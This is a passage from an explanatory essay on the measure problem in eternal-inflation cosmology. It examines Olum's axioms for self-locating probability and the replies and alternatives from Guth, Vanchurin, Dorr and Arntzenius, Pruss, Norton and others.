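He compares this with two situations in which the same numbers cause no trouble. In the first, a finite multiverse has 9,900 regions, with the front door unlocked in 9,801 of them and the back door in 99. At 12:00:10, 9,800 of the front-door regions end, which leaves 1 with the front door unlocked and 99 with the back. You should run to the back because, although your world will most likely end before the tiger matters, the back door is probably the unlocked one if you survive to reach it. In the second,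 a timer swaps the locks at 12:00:10, so the back door is probably locked now but will probably be unlocked when you get there. Neither explanation applies in Olum's own case, because you are sure to reach the door and the lock is sure to stay as it is.

Guth and Vanchurin's paper predates the tiger example, but Olum takes its treatment of bets to recommend the back door, since the "payment" comes on arrival. The rule of judging every bet by the odds at the time of payment has some merit, because a person who follows it will not buy a ticket for 99 cents that she knows she will value at 1 cent ten seconds later. But her present belief does not affect any choice whose result comes after the switch. She is 99 percent sure that the front door is unlocked, yet she would never act on that belief. Since she is certain to arrive, "the back door is unlocked" and "I will find the back door unlocked"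 are true in exactly the same cases, yet she gives the first a probability of 1 percent and the second 99 percent.

Guth and Vanchurin can answer that the two figures count different sets of events. That answer is mathematically consistent, but the tiger example makes it hard to see how such numbers could be anyone's degrees of belief. Under the scale-factor cutoff, the bias over such short periods is far too small for a real person to notice, but Olum's objection is one of principle.

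### Measuring the same thing twice

The trouble also reaches ordinary laboratory work. Noorbala and Vanchurin (2010), in *Geocentric cosmology*, considered experiments with two measurements, one after the other. Elementary probability requires that

p(first result, then second) = p(first result) × p(second result, given the first)

and most cutoffs violate this. The count for the first measurement includes laboratories that reach the cutoff before making the second, while the count for the pair leaves them out. If the cutoff's clock runs at a rate that depends on the first result, the two counts have different proportions.

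One example has two types of region, 1 and 2, which expand at rates H₁ and H₂. Each laboratory measures the energy of empty space, which sets the expansion rate, and measures it again after a time ℓ. The result does not change, so "type 1 both times" should be as likely as "type 1 the first time". Under the scale-factor cutoff, however, the odds of type 1 against type 2 are multiplied by e^(γℓ(H₂−H₁)), because the cutoff's clock runs faster where space expands faster. If ℓ(H₂−H₁) is 0.01 and γ is about 3, repeating the measurement is enough to change even odds to 1.03 to 1.

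The proper-time cutoff avoids this problem because the experiment takes equally long in both kinds of region, but the microwave background rules that cutoff out. Noorbala and Vanchurin find no mathematical contradiction in the other cutoffs, but the resulting numbers cannot all serve as predictions for experiments. They suggest, as one remedy, using a measure only once, to set the probabilities for the initial state, and using ordinary physics for everything afterwards. Applied to the cards at 12:00, this would fix the chance of blue at 1/3 and keep it there, which satisfies Axiom 1 but leaves the pairs in disagreement at 12:30.

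### After Olum's paper

No direct reply to Olum has turned up from Guth or from Bousso and his co-authors. Vanchurin moved some way toward Olum's view. In *Dynamical systems of eternal inflation* (2012), he cites Olum's paper among those showing that popular measures lead to logical inconsistencies, and he calls it paradoxical for the probabilities of past events to change with time. He suggests that the mistake may be assigning probabilities to momentary local states instead of trajectories.

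Three years later, Vanchurin (2015), in *Cosmic Logic*, listed Olum's argument as a version of the Guth–Vanchurin paradox but did not try to answer it. The paper raised a separate objection to cutoffs, which give zero probability to observers who live forever and a positive probability to those who do not. If one models observers as computer programs, telling the two apart means deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can do this. Vanchurin concluded that cutoff measures are incomputable unless one sets a maximum length for an observer's life.

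Physicists have nevertheless continued to propose cutoffs. *4-volume cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2019) introduces a new global time variable to avoid faults in older cutoffs. The light-cone time cutoff, for example, assigns overwhelmingly more probability to universes in which empty space has negative energy.

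## Other ways out and what they do to observer counting

Time cutoffs cause problems because they fall partway through some people's lives. Pocket-based measures avoid this by assigning weights to whole pocket universes and then counting the observers inside each. Olum accepts that these measures obey both of his axioms in simple cases, but he rejects them for other reasons.

### Measures that count whole lives

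If conditions are the same throughout a pocket, one can count everyone in a very large sphere, from birth to death. Nobody drops out of the count between 12:00 and 12:30, so Axiom 1 holds. People who meet are in the same pocket and count equally, so Axiom 2 holds. This doesn't contradict the proof, which needs only one possible universe in which every measure fails. These measures would also fail in a pocket where the card machine ran forever.

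One of Olum's objections concerns Q, the size of the density differences in the early universe from which galaxies later grew. In our universe Q is about 1 part in 100,000. Pocket-based measures favour pockets with more volume, which are those where inflation lasted longest. The properties of the field that determine how long inflation lasts also affect Q, so these measures push Q very strongly toward extremely large or extremely small values. This result is known as the Q catastrophe.

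Another problem is Boltzmann brains, observers that random fluctuations produce in nearly empty space, with false memories of a past. Ordinary observers need stars, so they exist only for a limited time after a pocket forms. But a pocket whose empty space has positive energy expands forever, and a brain can appear in it at any time. A part of the pocket that starts with a finite volume therefore produces finitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains. A measure that counts whole histories includes this infinite future, which protects Axiom 1 but also lets the brains dominate. Olum, Upadhyay and Vilenkin (2021), in *Black holes and up-tunneling suppress Boltzmann brains*, call the conclusion that we are such brains nonsensical, because our observations would then have no connection to the universe we live in.

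A cleverer pocket-based measure might avoid the failed predictions of extreme Q and Boltzmann brains. Collisions between pockets are a more basic difficulty because they make some parts of a pocket different from others, and the method of counting in a large sphere relies on uniform conditions.

The 2021 paper offers a way to keep Boltzmann brains rare. In empty space at temperature T, an object of mass M appears at a rate proportional to e^(−M/T), so light objects are far more common than heavy ones. The lightest black holes have roughly the Planck mass, about 2 × 10^−5 grams. If every Boltzmann brain must be heavier than that, black holes form much more often than brains. Each black hole swallows some of the freely falling paths that the scale-factor cutoff uses to measure volume. Eventually so few paths remain in old, empty regions that ordinary observers in new regions outnumber the brains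 in the old ones. Space must expand by a factor of about e^(e^(10^60)) before this matters, but the cutoff's limit allows for any amount of expansion. A human brain easily exceeds the Planck mass, but it is uncertain whether a much lighter computer could reproduce human thought.

This rescues only the scale-factor cutoff, which violates one of the axioms in the card machine, as every global cutoff does. In a pocket-based measure, the black holes remove volume far too slowly to offset the expansion, so the number of brains remains infinite. Olum and colleagues still reject pocket-based measures because of the Q catastrophe. They adopt the scale-factor cutoff because it agrees reasonably well with observation, and they admit that no known principle determines which measure is correct.

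### Describing only what one observer can reach

Complementarity denies that a single description can cover the whole multiverse. Suppose observer A has an indistinguishable twin, B, too far away for any signal to ever pass between them. Under complementarity, one can describe a universe containing A or one containing B, but not both at once, so there is no need to ask which of them you are. Olum agrees that this avoids his proof, but replies that it still requires a specific procedure for determining probabilities. Even a description of A's surroundings alone needs a way to assign probabilities to what A might see.

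Friedrich, Hebecker and colleagues give such a procedure in *A Local Wheeler-DeWitt Measure for the String Landscape* (2022). They treat only the physics inside an observer's horizon as real, and they assume that a horizon-sized region of endlessly expanding space has a finite number of independent quantum states. Their equation for the quantum state of the universe includes a source term for the creation of universes from nothing, and it leads to a probability for each type of region. *End-of-the-World Branes and Inflationary Predictions for Rocky and Swampy Landscapes* (2024) extends the method to observers who live after inflation ends in their region. It also argues that only finitely many independent observers can appear in regions that eventually collapse. Where the number of observers is finite, ordinary counting satisfies both axioms. The drawbacks are that the approach does not treat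 most of the multiverse as real, and that its predictions depend on how universes begin, which physicists still dispute.

Khoury and Wong (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning in Eternal Inflation*, also follow a single worldline and present their method as a solution to the measure problem. They treat the worldline's history as a random walk among vacua, the possible states of empty space. The walk moves from one vacuum to another with fixed probabilities until it reaches one that it cannot leave. Nobody knows where the walk began or how long it lasted before our pocket formed, so they treat all starting points and all times alike. The probability of a vacuum is then the expected number of times the walk enters it, divided by the expected total number of moves.

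Suppose the walk starts in vacuum A. It moves to B with probability 3/4 and directly to C with probability 1/4. From B it always moves to C, where it ends. On average it enters B 0.75 times and C once, out of 1.75 moves, so B has probability 3/7 and C has 4/7.

Khoury and Wong do not count observers. They conclude that we are not Boltzmann brains, because the walk typically reaches vacua like ours long before such brains form. But they rule out brains that appear much later in our own pocket only by assuming that we exist soon after it formed.

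Both axioms hold for the probabilities this method gives. An observer changes her probabilities for different vacua only by ordinary Bayesian updating, and roommates are in the same vacuum, so they agree about it. But the three roommates in the card machine differ only in their cards, and the method gives no probability for which of them you are. Olum's definition requires a measure to give that probability, and any rule added to supply it must violate one of the axioms. One could weight people by the share of the original worldlines that reach them, for example, but then later people would count for much less than earlier ones.

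### Giving observers unequal weights

Unequal weights can add up to 1 even when the number of observers is infinite. In the card machine, for example, the three people from step N could share a total weight of 1/2^N equally. The weights then sum to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and the probability of a blue card is 1/3. Everyone keeps her weight for life, so the probability is still 1/3 at 12:30 and Axiom 1 holds. But a red observer from step 4 may now share an apartment with a blue observer from step 8, who has only a sixteenth of her weight. Each person gives her own card a 1/3 chance of being blue and her neighbour's a 2/3 chance, so Axiom 2 fails. Other lifelong weights fail too, because they fix a single probability for blue, which cannot equal both the 1/3 required by the groups of three and the 1/2 required by the pairs.

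The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2013), in *The Measure Problem*, objects more generally to unequal weights. If you think you are more likely to be person 5 than person 6, everyone with your evidence will think the same about herself. Pruss finds it absurd that people with exactly the same evidence should disagree in this way.

Dorr and Arntzenius are willing to let people's positions matter. They count within ever larger spheres to get their answer of 1/2 for the chessboard of black and white houses, and this answer conflicts with permutation-invariance. Under permutation-invariance, if a relation links every observer to exactly one observer, with nobody left out and nobody linked to twice, then "I am in a black house" must be as probable as "the person I am linked to is in a black house".

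Dorr and Arntzenius refute the principle by placing all the observers in a line with no first or last member, so that every third person is in a black house. If each person is linked to the next, you must give equal probability to three claims: that you are in a black house, that the next person is, and that the person after her is. Exactly one of these is true, so each has probability 1/3. But if the observers are lined up so that every fourth person is in a black house, the same reasoning gives 1/4. You can satisfy the principle for every line only by being certain that the number of observers is finite. Dorr and Arntzenius take this as a decisive reason to give up the principle.

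They prefer spheres to these lines because spheres are simpler. An ordering that gives an answer other than 1/2 has to jump around the board in ever larger leaps. Sometimes, though, two rules are about equally simple. Imagine an infinite road with a wall across it, where the houses are 100 metres apart to the west of the wall and 10 kilometres apart to the east. Counting by distance gives a probability of 100/101 that you live in the west, while adding equal numbers of houses on each side gives 1/2. Dorr and Arntzenius recommend a weighted average:

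P(I am F) = w₁μ₁(F) + w₂μ₂(F) + …

where each μ is a simple measure and simpler ones generally receive a larger weight w. With equal weights, the probability of living in the west is about 0.745. In cosmology, some simple measures make evidence like ours fantastically improbable, as the proper-time cutoff does. Once you take your evidence into account, those measures have almost no influence on the average. Dorr and Arntzenius think that this is how cosmologists already work when they discard a measure and look for another.

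### Whether the refutation reaches Axiom 2

Axiom 2 is permutation-invariance restricted to people who meet. If the relation is "shares an apartment with", permutation-invariance requires "my card is blue" and "my neighbour's card is blue" to be equally probable, which is what Axiom 2 requires for a pair. For a group of three, the relation can be "sits to the left of" at a round table.

The refutation does not apply directly to this restricted form, because it links people who may be any distance apart and never meet. When the people on the chessboard are let out, they explore only their own neighbourhood. Moving everyone a limited distance does not change the proportions in very large spheres, so 1/2 is compatible with any meetings they have.

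However, Axiom 1 removes much of the restriction. If you are going to meet someone at 12:30 and will learn nothing before then, you must already think her card is as likely to be blue as yours. So the two axioms together apply to any matching of people that future meetings could produce, however far apart the people are now. If there is no limit on waiting or travel, this is close to full permutation-invariance, and Olum's machine is a physical version of the refutation. Someone who finds the refutation convincing should expect one of the axioms to fail in such a universe.

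Averaging over measures does not help. At 12:30, a cutoff based on external time gives blue a probability of 1/2, and one based on the observers' own time gives 1/3. With equal weights, the average is 5/12, which violates both axioms. The probability has risen from 1/3 without any new information, and each neighbour gives their own card a 5/12 chance of being blue but the other's a 7/12 chance. Dorr and Arntzenius could accept this, because they do not expect precise principles to settle what is reasonable in every infinite world. But they would have to give up the idea that a reasonable person's probabilities always satisfy Olum's axioms.

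### Doing without the probabilities

Pruss thinks there are no useful probabilities in these situations, and he illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle about dice. Infinitely many players each toss a die without seeing the result. On each of the next six days, they go in pairs into rooms that each contain a sealed chest. A player's name is in the chest only on the day that matches the number she rolled. Because infinitely many players rolled each number, the organisers can pair them each day so that every chest contains exactly one name.

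On day 1, Smith is in a room with Jones. The chance that the chest contains Smith's name seems to be 1/6, the chance that she rolled a 1. But then Jones's chance is also 1/6, and the two add up to only 1/3, although the chest certainly contains one of their names. If the chance is 1/2 instead, it should be 1/2 every day, and Smith's chances over the six days add up to 3, although her name appears only once. The conflict resembles the one in the card machine, except that one of the numbers comes from an ordinary die.

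Pruss worries that ordinary predictions fail too. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people with your memories are about to roll a die. Infinitely many of them will roll a 1, and infinitely many will not. He argues that if no measure is justified, you cannot say your chance of rolling a 1 is 1/6 or predict the result of any other experiment, so scientific evidence for such a universe would undermine itself.

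He also rejects the weaker rule of finite additivity, which Dorr and Arntzenius accept. Suppose you and an opponent each receive a whole number, with no number more likely than any other, and the larger number wins. Whatever number you see, only finitely many are smaller, so you become certain you have lost. You know in advance that this will happen, and you would pay not to look at your number.

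One reply to the worry about dice is that their chances do not come from counting people. Norton (2018), in *Eternal inflation*, compares the pocket universes to an infinite array of fair coins, one of which is ours. The physics of coin tossing gives our coin a 1/2 chance of landing heads, however many other coins there are. The difficulty arises when we try to calculate the probability by comparing the number of heads with the number of tails. Olum's definition of a measure makes this comparison hard to avoid because it treats the contents of the whole multiverse as known, including how every coin landed.

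Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, similarly distinguishes not knowing which possible world is real from not knowing who you are in a world whose facts are all fixed. In the second case, no physical process assigned you to one person instead of another, and Adlam argues that you are not rationally required to assign any particular probabilities. Neither 1/3 nor 1/2 would then be the correct answer about the cards. Adlam adds that any way of updating such probabilities is permissible if the results are consistent, so Axiom 1 would not be required either.

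Norton wants to preserve some form of reasoning about which pocket is ours, so he keeps permutation-invariance and gives up probability. Renumbering the pockets can turn any infinite set that leaves out infinitely many pockets into any other such set, so all these sets must have the same chance, which he labels "as likely as not". A finite set of pockets is "unlikely", and a set that leaves out only finitely many is "likely". The same logic applies to a lottery that draws a whole number without favouring any.

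This removes the contradiction in the card machine. Infinitely many observers have blue cards and infinitely many do not, so every observer is as likely as not to have a blue card, both at 12:00 and at 12:30. Three roommates can each be as likely as not to have the only blue card among them, because chances of this kind cannot be added the way probabilities can.

The new logic predicts very little. Norton's example is the density of a pocket universe, measured relative to the density at which space is flat. A value between 0.8 and 1.2 has the same chance as a value between 0.9 and 1.1, as long as infinitely many pockets fall inside and outside each range. Repeated sampling does not help, because in 1,000 draws from the infinite lottery, getting no even numbers has the same chance as getting 500 of them. Norton accepts that this leaves eternal inflation without predictions that could help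 decide whether it is true.

### Which inferences need a measure

In a finite world, however large, one can reason from the number of observers without these difficulties. Dorr and Arntzenius propose that, before you consider your evidence, your probability of having some property should equal the share of all observers' time that you expect people with that property to occupy. Suppose one theory implies that 1 in 20 people who perform an experiment will get a certain result, and another implies 1 in 1,000. If you get that result, your evidence favours the first theory by 50 to 1. The same reasoning counts against a finite universe full of Boltzmann brains, because very few such brains would have experiences as orderly as drinking tea at a desk. People can still disagree about what counts as an observer, or about whether a theory deserves extra credit for predicting more observers, but those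 disagreements don't depend on the world being infinite.

Some inferences also remain justified in an infinite world without a general solution to the measure problem. If Norton's reply to Pruss is right, a known physical chance can determine what to expect from the next roll of a die. On the chessboard, one way of counting is so much simpler than the others that 1/2 remains a reasonable answer.

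A measure is necessary when an argument compares infinite classes of observers in different places or at different times. This includes arguments about how much energy in empty space a typical observer should measure, and about whether ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains. Evidence then tests the theory and the measure together, so a bad prediction may refute only the measure. For example, the observed temperature of the microwave background refuted the proper-time cutoff. Dorr and Arntzenius conclude that such evidence counts against an infinite universe itself only if every simple measure that fits the universe makes our observations extremely improbable, and they see no sign of that for eternal inflation.
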